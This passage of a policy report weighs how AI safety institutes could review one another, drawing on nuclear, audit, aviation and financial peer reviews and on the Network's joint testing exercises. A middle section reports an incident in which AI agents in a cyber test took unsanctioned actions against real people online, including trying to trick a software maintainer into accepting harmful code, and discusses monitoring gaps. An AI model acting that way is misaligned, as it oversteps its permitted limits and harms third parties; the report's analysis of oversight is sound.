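The INTOSAI model is too loose for AI institutes in two respects. The host can pick any part of its work for review, so an institute with excellent testing software could offer that and leave out its dealings with AI companies. The IRRS rule that a full mission must cover every core module is much safer. INTOSAI reviewers also do not normally judge the quality of individual audits, so a similar AI review would describe how an institute plans and approves its evaluations without establishing whether any of them were sound.

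The auditors, however, are ahead of everyone else on independence. It comes first in INTOSAI's list of review questions, and INTOSAI's *Lessons Learnt* (2024) draws on a series of peer reviews devoted to it. Those reviews are based on the Lima Declaration, in which the audit offices themselves stated that they can work objectively only if they are independent of the bodies they audit and protected from outside influence. AI institutes could adopt a similar declaration through the Network without first asking ten governments to negotiate a treaty. It would not bind governments, but reviewers could cite it if a minister had told an institute what to publish.

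INTOSAI also advises against reciprocal reviews, in which two offices examine each other, because outsiders may doubt that either is objective. The Network should adopt this rule, because Britain and the United States would otherwise be the obvious pair to review each other. INTOSAI reviewers serve in a personal capacity, so their own offices do not have to endorse what they write. This rule would also be useful to the Network, because a British expert could criticise the American centre without the criticism becoming the official view of the British government.

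### Reviews that put pressure on states

Some international reviews have serious economic consequences. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines, airports and air traffic services, and publishes each state's level of compliance with its standards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that national authorities, rather than ICAO, ground airlines. If the American aviation regulator decides that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can ban that country's airlines from flying to the United States. China and the European Union have related policies. Similarly, ports turn away or detain ships from countries that fall below International Maritime Organization standards.

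The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and its members evaluate one another. FATF teams assess whether a country has the right laws and, separately, whether its authorities apply them effectively. The task force publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses, which makes banks elsewhere warier of doing business with them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) says that many countries that are not full members follow the standards anyway because they consider it in their own interest.

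The table compares these two with the reviews that carry less pressure.

| Review | Who undergoes it | Yardstick | Worst likely consequence | Use for AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPM arrangement | Measurement institutes | ISO/IEC 17025 and comparison results | The database greys out a capability claim | High, for checking test results |
| ILAC and IAF, now merged | Accreditation bodies | ISO/IEC 17011 | Loss of recognition abroad | Low, unless institutes approve private evaluators |
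| INTOSAI | Audit offices | Professional standards chosen with the host | An embarrassing report, if published | High, for independence |
| ICAO | States' aviation oversight | ICAO standards | Other states ban the country's airlines | Low |
| FATF | States' financial controls | FATF standards | Public listing; banks become cautious | Low, apart from testing practice separately from rules |

Some evidence suggests that economic pressure works. Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. The study compared treaties on many subjects, so it is only indirect evidence about penalties attached to a review. Still, a government that could lose its air links has a stronger motive to fix a problem than Japan had after its first IRRS mission in 2007.

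This kind of pressure would suit AI institutes badly. An airline ban affects an industry that the reviewed authority supervises, but most institutes don't supervise anyone. Punishing a country's AI companies because its testing laboratory kept poor records would make little sense. It would also give institutes, which are not obliged to host reviews, a strong reason to hide their mistakes from reviewers.

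### Proposals to certify countries

Trager and colleagues propose using this kind of pressure on whole countries. An International AI Organization would certify that a state's regulation of civilian AI meets minimum standards, while national regulators would supervise companies. States would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries or that used such AI anywhere in their supply chains. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

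International sanctions often fail because each state would rather let others bear the cost. Under the proposal, a state might have to write the import and export bans into its own law before it could get a certificate. States would then enforce the bans by default, and would have to act together to avoid doing so.

Trager and colleagues also try to protect commercial secrets. Companies would deal with their own national regulator, so a country with leading developers would not have to let international inspectors into those developers' laboratories. Countries that cannot monitor companies themselves could ask the organisation to do it.

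The plan depends on countries being able to do without the one they exclude. This is plausible in aviation, where the United States can easily manage without the airlines of a small country with poor oversight. But American companies build many of the AI models that other countries want to use, and the United States has great influence over the supply of advanced chips. If the United States refused certification, an import ban might hurt the countries that imposed it more than it hurt the United States. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of states and expanding, which would make agreement easier but would not remove this problem.

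Ho and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with the certification proposal, describe a wider range of four institutions: a scientific commission to assess AI's risks and opportunities, an organisation to set and perhaps monitor standards, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint safety research project. Monitoring by the standards organisation could range from self-reporting by states, through reviews like those of ICAO and FATF, to inspections of large data centres. Ho and colleagues warn that agreement becomes harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive, and that international standards tend to be slow to write while AI changes quickly.

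Both papers date from 2023, before the first institutes existed. They cover how to make states regulate AI companies, not how well a testing body does its work. Certification would also require states to have an AI regulator, which most of the Network's members lack.

### What others have proposed since

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for AI institutes to review one another as nuclear regulators do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) surveys 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and describes no such scheme. This suggests that no proposal exists but is far from conclusive, because the survey dates from August 2025 and a proposal could easily be in a policy brief it did not cover.

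Many of the works Hatz reviewed discuss an "IAEA for AI", often critically. Critics point out that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies dominate AI, and that governments disagree about the risks. The first two objections concern the IAEA's checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They are much weaker against reviews of a government office, although disagreement about the risks is a problem for both. Other papers use American nuclear and aviation regulators as models for a domestic AI regulator. In Hatz's account, these papers discuss what powers such a regulator needs, not whether foreign colleagues should examine it.

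In the most recent relevant proposal, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), the China-based World Internet Conference recommended that countries begin by exchanging methods and evaluating models jointly, and "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, one of Trager's co-authors, was among the project's three leaders.

The same project assessed how well 24 countries are prepared to govern advanced AI, using 130 indicators and public information. Fewer than 40% had reasonably stable arrangements for adversarial testing, system-level evaluation and safety audits. The sample included eight of the Network's ten members, plus China and India. Published documents can be assessed without a country's invitation, so this method can cover countries that would never admit a review team. But it cannot show whether an institute follows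 its own procedures, and it tends to favour governments that publish a lot.

### Should institutes accept each other's test results?

Mutual recognition would be attractive for AI evaluations because developers would not have to prepare the same model for several institutes in the busy weeks before a release. Canada or Kenya could also rely on a British result for a model that its own staff never had access to. Some existing schemes go further. According to Trager and colleagues, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which runs peer reviews among bodies that test electrical equipment, does not let jurisdictions repeat each other's tests.

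But a model's score depends heavily on how people test it, whereas a steel kilogram weighs almost exactly the same in every laboratory. In another invented example, two institutes each draw 500 questions at random from the same large pool and put them to the same model. One reports 70% correct and the other 62%. The standard uncertainties from the choice of questions are about 2.1 and 2.2 percentage points, which combine to 3.0. Doubling that gives 6 points, so a gap of 8 points counts as disagreement.

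If the first institute let the model use a calculator and the second did not, they measured different things and neither made a mistake. The World Internet Conference likewise warns that evaluators may reach different conclusions about the same model if they use different benchmarks, risk categories and adversarial tasks.

The institutes could include the effect of such choices in their uncertainty. If each added a standard uncertainty of 4 points for its prompts and tools, the permitted gap would grow to about 13 points and the two results would agree. But this agreement would mean little, because under the same rule the institutes could not distinguish a model that scores 70% from one that scores 58%. A better solution is to fix the prompts, tools and number of attempts in a protocol. The scores would then be comparable, but they would test how well institutes follow instructions rather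 than how well they find a model's abilities.

Combining the scores into a reference value can also be misleading. When laboratories weigh a kilogram, their errors can go in either direction, so an average is a sensible estimate. In a test of the most a model can do, many errors lead to underestimates, because an unskilled tester may not get the model to perform at its best. If one institute gets a model to complete a dangerous task and four others fail, the average is irrelevant, because the model can do the task as long as the one success is genuine. Reviewers should then ask the other four institutes what they missed.

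Making sure that every institute tests the same version of a model is easier. A company can change the model behind its online service without the testers noticing, but institutes can avoid this by comparing results on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and checking that they all have the same file. They can also test their copies at the same time, whereas a metal weight used by metrologists may spend 18 months in transit, long enough for an AI model to become obsolete.

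Mutual recognition would be of little use at present, even if the scores were reliable. A calibration certificate is valuable because a customer or regulator requires one, but outside the EU no member of the Network requires developers to undergo a binding evaluation. Stopping repeat tests could also reduce safety. Two teams that attack the same model independently may find different weaknesses, so if the second team accepts the first team's report instead of testing, it may miss a serious weakness.

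The institutes should therefore start by recognising narrow skills, as metrologists do. BIPM lists a laboratory's ability to measure a particular quantity, over a stated range and with a stated uncertainty, rather than its ability to measure in general. An AI institute could ask its peers to accept that it can run automated multiple-choice tests on text models to within a stated margin, without claiming the same for tests of agents. For new fields, metrologists use pilot studies, which let laboratories practise but do not normally count as sufficient evidence for a capability claim. The Network's joint testing exercises are roughly at that stage.

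## What could institutes examine in one another?

Reviewers could examine the quality of an institute's evaluations, the safety of its tests, its independence, and its reporting. The Network's members already compare their evaluations in joint testing exercises. They have much less experience of letting one another examine the other three areas, although the British institute's incident in July 2026 gave them all a reason to start with the safety of their tests.

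### The quality of evaluations

The Network has published three joint testing exercises, the last of which had two separate parts.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, a test in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | About 700 prompts per language, ten languages | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated one language each |
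| Agents, July 2025: fraud and data leaks | One closed and one open-weight model | 156 tasks per language, nine languages | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations |
| Agents, July 2025: cybersecurity | Two open-weight models | 119 hacking puzzles | UK, EU AI Office, Australia |

The pilot is the best example of institutes disagreeing and then finding out why. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how three institutes gave the model the same school maths problems, each with eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Singapore first measured 89.9% correct, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States.

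The teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and that they had set different limits on how long the model could reason. After the fix, Singapore's score rose by more than six points to 96.2%, which showed that the testing software had understated the model's ability.

The British and American scores still differ by 1.6 points. If the published margins of 0.6 and 0.5 are standard uncertainties, as their size suggests, they combine to 0.78. Metrologists comparing two steel weights would count a difference of more than twice the combined uncertainty, here 1.56, as a disagreement. By that rule, the scores narrowly disagree. The rule is slightly lenient in this case, because both institutes used the same questions, so chance in the choice of questions affected both scores alike.

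The joint debugging also broke those metrologists' rule against telling a laboratory how far its result is from the others. Singapore's team knew that its score was low and roughly by how much. It found a real fault and honestly published both figures. But a team whose score happens to match everyone else's has little reason to look for bugs.

The reading test includes some questions that the text does not answer, to check whether the model will make up an answer. The American institute scored the model at 82.7, Singapore's at 77.5 and Britain's at 73.3. The gap did not come from bugs; the American institute had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions. None of the three scores is wrong, but a minister who received only one could be misled about what the model can do.

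Human judgement caused more of the trouble in the later exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second exercise, for which nine members helped translate over 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy and other harms. The models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. Native speakers graded the answers alongside an AI judge, and some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The report puts both models at 20 to 30 billion parameters, but the open version of Mistral Large has 123 billion. The difference is unexplained, so a reviewer would begin by asking for the exact model file.

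Agents were even harder to grade. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes fraud and data-leak tests in which one model behaved safely in 33–57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14–35%. One AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 15–36% of tasks, and the other on 23–41%. When they disagreed, the AI judges were usually too lenient. For example, they classified a request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. With that much disagreement, an automatic grade alone is a very unreliable measure of safety.

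Some tasks in the cybersecurity part were broken. One gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed another task every time, apparently because the test environment could not download a file that an ordinary browser could open. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Many of these tasks could still be solved another way, so the faults did not necessarily cause the failures, but the scores probably understate both models' abilities.

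### Is joint testing already peer review?

In the pilot, which came close to peer review, foreign colleagues read an institute's code and logs, found a fault in its method and saw it corrected. An IRRS team does not examine a regulator's technical calculations this closely.

Because of how the later exercises divided the work, they did not show whether Canada or Kenya can test a model well on its own. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded what each of the ten members did in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Canada and Kenya have no documented model run in any of the three. Kenya, which now has an institute with a permanent evaluation team, wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them. Canada translated, graded and analysed. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether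 either country had chosen this role.

A review team would choose two or three finished evaluations from the institute's ordinary work, whereas joint exercises use tasks prepared for the occasion. The team would ask for the plan written before testing began, the complete logs, any discarded runs, and the sample of automatic grades that people had checked. A finding might read: "The institute should consider stating in advance how much effort it will spend improving its prompts, and reporting results for more than one level of effort."

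The exercises produced no findings of this kind. They offered general lessons for evaluators that weren't addressed to any particular institute, and no follow-up check was planned. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after it.

### The safety of testing

On 28 July 2026, the security team of the British AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents in a routine cyber test had been taking unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found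 no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most that the models could do. The agents did not break out of their test environment.

AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It also disabled internal access to the most capable models. But the agents' activity had begun on 25 July, so it may have continued for up to three days before anyone noticed. The institute's general security monitoring detected it, since AISI had no system for watching the test while it ran.

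In August AISI published an account of what had happened, after notifying GitHub, which hosts the software project. It also contacted other affected parties. Its 35-page technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to Pinsent Masons. Several were AISI's own decisions. Nobody had told the agents what they were not allowed to do online, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means.

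The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes that it had promised to make before restarting them:

- tighter controls on what agents can reach online;
- monitoring of evaluations in real time;
- a reassessment of how it designs tests and the environments they run in.

Several teams worked on this, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. On 1 October, nine weeks after the alert, AISI announced that it could resume most of its evaluations, though some security work remained. Three weeks later, it published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

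The response was fast and unusually open, but reviewers would learn more from the decisions AISI made before July. It had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models, and by its own account it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It knew how to limit access, because it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. A reviewer would therefore ask who had decided to make an exception for these tests, and when anyone last checked that decision.

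A peer review in the spring of 2026 might still have missed the problem. AISI says its settings were common practice among evaluators of advanced models, so reviewers from other institutes could easily have seen nothing odd. The IRRS team of 2007 had the same difficulty with Japan's regulator, whose closeness to industry looked normal to other regulators. The best protection is a fixed list of plain questions that reviewers must ask even when the answer seems obvious, such as who is watching a test overnight and whether that person can stop it.

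The team would request the risk assessment for each high-risk test, the name of whoever approved it, a list of everything the agents could reach, and a log of alerts and near misses. A finding could read: "The institute should renew its approval of internet access each time it tests a more capable model."

AISI also planned an outside review of the incident by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and in August the two were still working out its scope. An investigation of one incident is narrower than a peer review, which would check whether the institute's other tests have the same weakness. AISI has started checking this itself by auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

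### Independence from developers and ministers

Adan and colleagues suggest four questions about how much an evaluator depends on whoever grants it access, and a reviewer could use them almost unchanged. Can the institute choose what to test without the developer's approval? Can it publish without restriction? Can it keep testing as new versions come out? Can it attack a model's safeguards without risking its access? An institute that works by voluntary agreement has to answer no to the first question for unreleased models.

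Much of the evidence should already be in the institute's files. Reviewers would ask for its access agreements, a list of every model it requested and the answer it got, and the time it had for each test. They would compare the draft a developer saw with the final report. They would also ask which testers used to work for the companies they test, and which have since left to join them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from ISED, the ministry that houses Canada's institute, already advises evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. A review team could reasonably suggest that an institute do this in every published report.

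Self-censorship is much harder to find, because no file contains the criticism that a tester decided not to write. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings, even if nobody censors them. Reviewers could interview testers individually. They could also compare how the institute writes about companies that grant it access with how it writes about models that anyone can download, whose developers have no access to withdraw. The models themselves may explain any difference, so the comparison would only suggest questions for the interviews.

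The July incident offers some evidence of how AISI treats the companies it depends on. AISI named models from two of these companies and described the models' behaviour in embarrassing detail. It also stressed that its own settings had partly enabled that behaviour, and that it was investigating further with both companies. This account seems fair, but it is also the one the companies would prefer. A reviewer could ask whether the companies saw a draft and what, if anything, they asked AISI to change.

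Ministers are a separate and less studied source of pressure. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as freedom from undue influence by developers and infrastructure suppliers. Their definition covers governments only when they supply the infrastructure. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether ministers have altered an institute's results.

Institutes could examine one another for political and industry influence, since the opportunity for it exists. The British institute is part of a ministry, and AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* says that the prime minister and the technology secretary launched it. The American centre promises to advocate for American interests and, according to NIST, develops its measurement methods "in close concert with industry", so reviewers in Washington would have to look for both kinds of influence.

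Ministers are entitled to set an institute's priorities. Peter Kyle's decision that the British institute should work on security rather than bias was a political choice, and reviewers from other countries should not overrule it. Reviewers should object if a minister changes a result, delays it until after a vote or blocks a report because it embarrasses an ally. To tell interference from priority-setting, they would ask who proposed each of the last ten evaluations, who approved publication and how long approval took. They might then recommend that the ministry put all its comments on draft test reports in writing and that the institute keep them.

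### Reporting: who learns the results?

Even a good test is of little use if nobody who can act on the result hears about it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help. AISI had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in. The result led the NCSC, an agency that companies listen to, to publicly urge organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

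A review team would trace three results in the same way, perhaps including one the institute would prefer not to revisit. It would ask when the developer, the security agency and the minister each received each result and what they did next. If a serious result took four months to reach the minister, the delay would deserve a finding even if the test was flawless.

Reviewers should also read the minister's short summary, since caveats are often dropped when results are summarized for senior officials. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. If the technical report gives the interval but the minister's summary describes the second model as more dangerous, the institute has a reporting problem.

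Institutes also withhold a lot of information. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that AISI had tested 22 models without naming them and had published only two detailed evaluations. It had found ways around every model's safeguards. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals, and published test questions may end up in the next model's training data.

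ISED recommends giving the public, trusted bodies and the developer different levels of detail. It counts the Network's members among the trusted bodies that could receive methods for defeating safeguards. Reviewers from other institutes could therefore in principle see material that the public cannot, if the host government consents.

A review team could ask for a list of everything the institute withheld in the past year, with a reason for each item, to judge whether the secrecy was necessary or just convenient. An institute without such a list has probably been deciding case by case. Reviewers could also check whether outsiders can find out how the institute runs its tests. When the American centre took on new voluntary evaluations in 2026, Cybersecurity Dive found it unclear which testing standards the centre would use.

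### Shared software and shared errors

In the 2025 cybersecurity exercise, Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia all used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. They also used an American version of one set of puzzles and analysed the results with a British statistical tool. Sharing these tools made their work easier to compare, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

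Suppose a model can solve 70% of a set of tasks, but the institutes' shared software cuts off long answers and lowers its score by 8 points. Three institutes then report 61%, 62% and 63%. Each score contains the shared error and a small error of the institute's own. When a reviewer subtracts one score from another, the shared error cancels out, so the institutes appear to confirm one another even though all three scores are about 8 points too low.

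The broken hacking puzzles were a real case of this. Any institute that used them would have recorded the same false failures, so comparing scores would not have revealed the faults. People found the faults by reading the transcripts.

An AI judge used by every institute can cause the same problem. In the agent exercise, the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best able to notice these mistakes had the least control over the scoring tools. India, for example, does not belong to the Network.

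Abandoning Inspect would be a mistake. If ten institutes each wrote their own software, they would have far more bugs between them, like the ones that lowered Singapore's maths score in the pilot, whereas a repair to shared software helps everyone who uses it. With less effort, a review team can rerun a small sample of tasks on other software, as the pilot did by using both Inspect and Moonshot, a testing toolkit that Singapore used in all three exercises. The team can also run the grading program on answers whose correct grades are already known. At least one reviewer should come from an institute that does not normally use the host's tools.

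### A five-day review of an imaginary institute

The following institute and its figures are invented. It has 40 staff, nine of whom test models for cyber capabilities, and it ran 12 such evaluations last year. It invites four foreign reviewers to examine only this work. In this example, the Network's members have adopted one binding requirement: "The institute shall be able to detect and stop unsafe behaviour during any test, at any hour."

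Two months before the visit, the institute sends a 15-page self-assessment comparing its practice with this requirement and with the guidance on automated tests from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institute reports that it monitors every run and that staff can stop any test, but admits that it rarely reads the transcripts of failed tasks. It attaches its procedures, access agreements and a list of the 12 evaluations.

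*Monday.* The reviewers interview the director and the testers separately. They pick two of the 12 evaluations themselves, one of them by drawing lots.

On Tuesday, the reviewers check the first evaluation, in which the institute reported that a model had solved 46 of 100 tasks. They read the transcripts of 20 of the 54 failures and find three in which a necessary file was missing. If the same share of all 54 failures were faulty, the institute would have to remove about eight tasks, and the score would be 46 of 92, or 50%. But 20 transcripts are a small sample. The number of faulty tasks could plausibly be anywhere from the 3 already found to about 20, which would put the score between 47% and 58%. The team therefore asks the institute to read the other 34 transcripts instead of announcing a corrected score.

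On Wednesday, the reviewers test the claim about monitoring. With the director's permission but without telling the testers, a security engineer starts a harmless program at 7 p.m. that behaves like an agent trying to reach a forbidden address. The monitoring system sends an alert to a shared mailbox within two minutes, but nobody opens the mailbox until 8:30 the next morning. The written procedure is otherwise correct, but it relies on someone being there to read the alert.

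On Thursday, the team examines the institute's relations with developers. Each developer may check a draft report for factual errors. The institute records every change the developer requests, whether it accepted the change and why, and it publishes the totals once a year. None of the reviewers' own institutes does this. The reviewers also trace one result to the ministry and find that it arrived within a week, with its uncertainty still stated.

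*Friday.* The reviewers finish their draft, the institute corrects two factual mistakes, and the team hands over three findings.

| Finding | What the team saw | Basis | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | An alert went unread for over 13 hours | The binding requirement | The institute should ensure that a person with authority to stop a test receives every alert immediately, at any hour |
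| Suggestion | 3 of 20 failed tasks had missing files | The Network's guidance, which is voluntary | The institute should consider checking all failed tasks for faults before it reports a score |
| Good practice | A public count of changes requested by developers | Clearly better than what the reviewers see elsewhere | The institute records and publishes how it responds to developers' comments on its drafts |

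The institute had already mentioned the unread transcripts in its self-assessment, and the report credits it for that. It had not known about the mailbox, and reading its documents would not have revealed the problem because they described a working system.

Within a month, the institute sets up a night rota and an automatic stop for any run that triggers a serious alert. Two years later, a follow-up team repeats the drill on a Sunday and closes the recommendation only after the run stops.

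## Who would run the reviews, and would governments let reviewers in?

Only the Network could realistically run a first round of reviews within about a year, and it would have to borrow nearly everything the IAEA provides for nuclear regulators. Governments would probably let foreign colleagues examine an institute's procedures and finished tests, but they may not give them access to unreleased models or secret intelligence. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models even from the British institute, one of the US government's closest partners in testing.

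### What the IAEA has and the Network lacks

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, took effect in 1957 and now has about 180 member states. It authorises the agency to set safety standards and to apply them to a country's nuclear activities when that country asks. A government that wants an IRRS mission therefore requests it from an organisation it already belongs to, and does not have to negotiate from scratch who may review it and against what standard.

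The Network has a mission statement and a coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations* describes the coordinator's job as helping to shape work on measurement, and mentions no charter, budget or staff. UK AISI refers to the UK's role as coordinator "in 2026", but a nuclear review takes four to seven years from request to follow-up and could outlast several coordinators. The members held their San Diego and Seoul meetings alongside AI research conferences. These arrangements are enough for agreeing on guidance, but peer reviews would need a permanent secretariat to keep records, so that a follow-up team in 2030 knows what an earlier team recommended in 2027.

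The IAEA supplies a trained coordinator for each mission, who helps keep the findings consistent across countries. Nobody has done this job for AI institutes, though retired IRRS coordinators could teach it.

Reviewers would be harder to find than for nuclear reviews. The nuclear review team that went to China in 2025 drew its experts from 17 countries. Excluding the host, the Network has only nine members, and some of them have very few testers.

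### Four possible hosts

The table compares four ways to organise the reviews. The speeds are rough guesses at how long a first review would take to arrange.

| Host | Trust | Expertise | Membership | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network, coordinated by the UK | Good among members, doubtful outside | Best at testing models; new to running reviews | Ten, without China or India | About a year |
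| OECD | Good among rich democracies | Very experienced at running reviews; few model testers | Includes seven of the Network's ten; not China, Singapore or Kenya | One to two years |
| A UN body | Widest in principle, but not in Washington | Would have to recruit | Nearly every country | Several years |
| Bilateral pairs | High within the pair, low outside | Depends on the pair | Two at a time | Months |

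The UK has a fair claim to run the Network's reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think its institute could be an honest broker on technical questions because neither AI superpower created it. But the institute needs American companies to give it access to their models, so some countries will doubt its neutrality. It also could not organise a review of itself, so another member, perhaps Singapore, would have to coordinate that one.

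The OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies, has used peer review for decades on subjects such as economic policy and development aid. In its aid reviews, officials from two member countries examine a third with the help of OECD staff. This is closer to what AI institutes need than anything the Network has organised so far. The OECD's weakness is technical, because experience in running economic reviews does not equip someone to judge whether a test of an AI agent was sound. The best arrangement might be for the OECD to lend the Network a few experienced organisers while the institutes choose the technical reviewers. Singapore and Kenya are not OECD members but could still take part, since the OECD often works with non-members and has published surveys of China's economy.

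A UN body would have the broadest membership but take the longest to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953. The IAEA's Statute took effect three and a half years later, and the first IRRS mission came almost half a century after that. The UN created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel's job is to summarise research. The present American government would also be unlikely to admit a UN team. According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), President Trump has said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

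Pairs of institutes could start soonest, and some already work closely together. Under the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, the two countries agreed to arrange secondments and share computing resources, including the British institute's priority access to a national AI computing facility for joint research. According to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, the two institutes also agreed in July 2025 to fund alignment research together. A British tester seconded to the Canadian institute may already see more of it than a reviewer would in a week.

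Institutes that share staff, computers and grants are poorly placed to review each other publicly, and INTOSAI advises its audit offices against reciprocal reviews for this reason. Such pairs would be better used to rehearse reviews. One institute could try out a draft questionnaire on the other, publish nothing, and tell the Network which questions were useless.

The G20 could give any of these hosts political backing, but it could not run reviews itself because it has no permanent secretariat. Britain takes over its presidency for 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he would use it to convene governments on AI (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). One of his four principles is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers manage their risks, but he did not say who would check those experts.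 A promise by G20 governments to have their own institutes reviewed would complement that principle and be easier for them than regulation.

### What would reviewers need to see?

Much of a useful review requires no secret information. Reviewers can interview staff, read procedures, run a night-time alarm drill and trace how an old result reached the minister, all without access to a new model. Their access to four kinds of material would be restricted. Each has a substitute, though sometimes a poor one.

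| Material | Who could refuse | What reviewers could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | The developer, or its government | A finished test of a released model |
| Classified threat information | The intelligence agency that supplied it | A security-cleared auditor from the host country, who checks the file and reports whether staff followed the procedure |
| Company secrets | The developer | The access agreement with technical details removed |
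| Weaknesses in the institute's own security | The institute or its ministry | Full access for the team, with publication delayed until the repair |

Classified information is the most difficult of these. Intelligence agencies usually share secrets on condition that the recipient does not pass them on without permission. The British institute might hold an American assessment of a cyber threat that it has no right to show a Japanese reviewer, even if its director wanted to. The auditor in the table would be a compromise, since the foreign team would have to trust someone from the host country about the classified material, where trust is hardest.

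Governments will sometimes let foreigners examine sensitive nuclear matters. Since the 1990s the IAEA has run a separate advisory service in which international experts review how a country protects its nuclear plants and materials against theft and sabotage, and their reports are confidential. AI institutes could eventually review the security of each other's test environments in the same way, but they should gain experience with ordinary reviews first.

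### Proposals on what institutes should share

The most detailed published proposal is Thurnherr (2025), *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, which covers what the British and American institutes should tell the rest of the Network. An institute first considers whether sharing a piece of information would do any good, for example by building trust or helping other institutes work faster. If it would, the institute then considers whether the information might include company secrets, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If both answers are clearly no, the institute should share the information. If either answer is yes, it should not share the information with the Network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. Unclear answers call for a case-by-case decision.

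Thurnherr arrives at three groups:

- Share by default: lessons about how to build and run an institute, evaluation and risk management standards, testing software, and definitions of an AI incident.
- Decide case by case: unfinished research, risk forecasts, detailed evaluation methods, and test results once the model is public.
- Do not share by default: unreleased models and results about them, model weights and other company secrets, and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

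Most of a peer review would fall into the first two groups. The lessons about running an institute include how it hires, approves its tests and handles alarms. Transcripts of finished tests would need more care, because the prompts that draw out a dangerous ability could also help a criminal.

Thurnherr's categories are stricter than a review needs, because they concern sharing with the whole Network, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. An institute could reasonably show a small review team a document that it would never send to the entire group. Suppose, for illustration, that each institute that receives a document has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. The risk of a leak is then about 8.6% if nine institutes receive it, and about 2% if only reviewers from two institutes see it. The risk should be lower still if the reviewers read it in the host's office and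 take no copies.

Canada's ISED suggests that evaluators with dangerous test questions, such as those on biological weapons, could describe how they built and validated the set and provide harmless synthetic examples instead of the questions themselves. A reviewer could then judge the method but couldn't spot a wrong answer in the marking key, so for the most important tests someone with a security clearance would still have to read a sample of the real questions and answers.

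Company objections could also affect the final report. At the November hearing, Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A review team could face similar demands, and Thurnherr warns that developers may withhold information from an institute that shares too much. The team should at least state in its report which passages it removed, at whose request and why.

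### The access dispute of September and October 2026

In July 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier that year, the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

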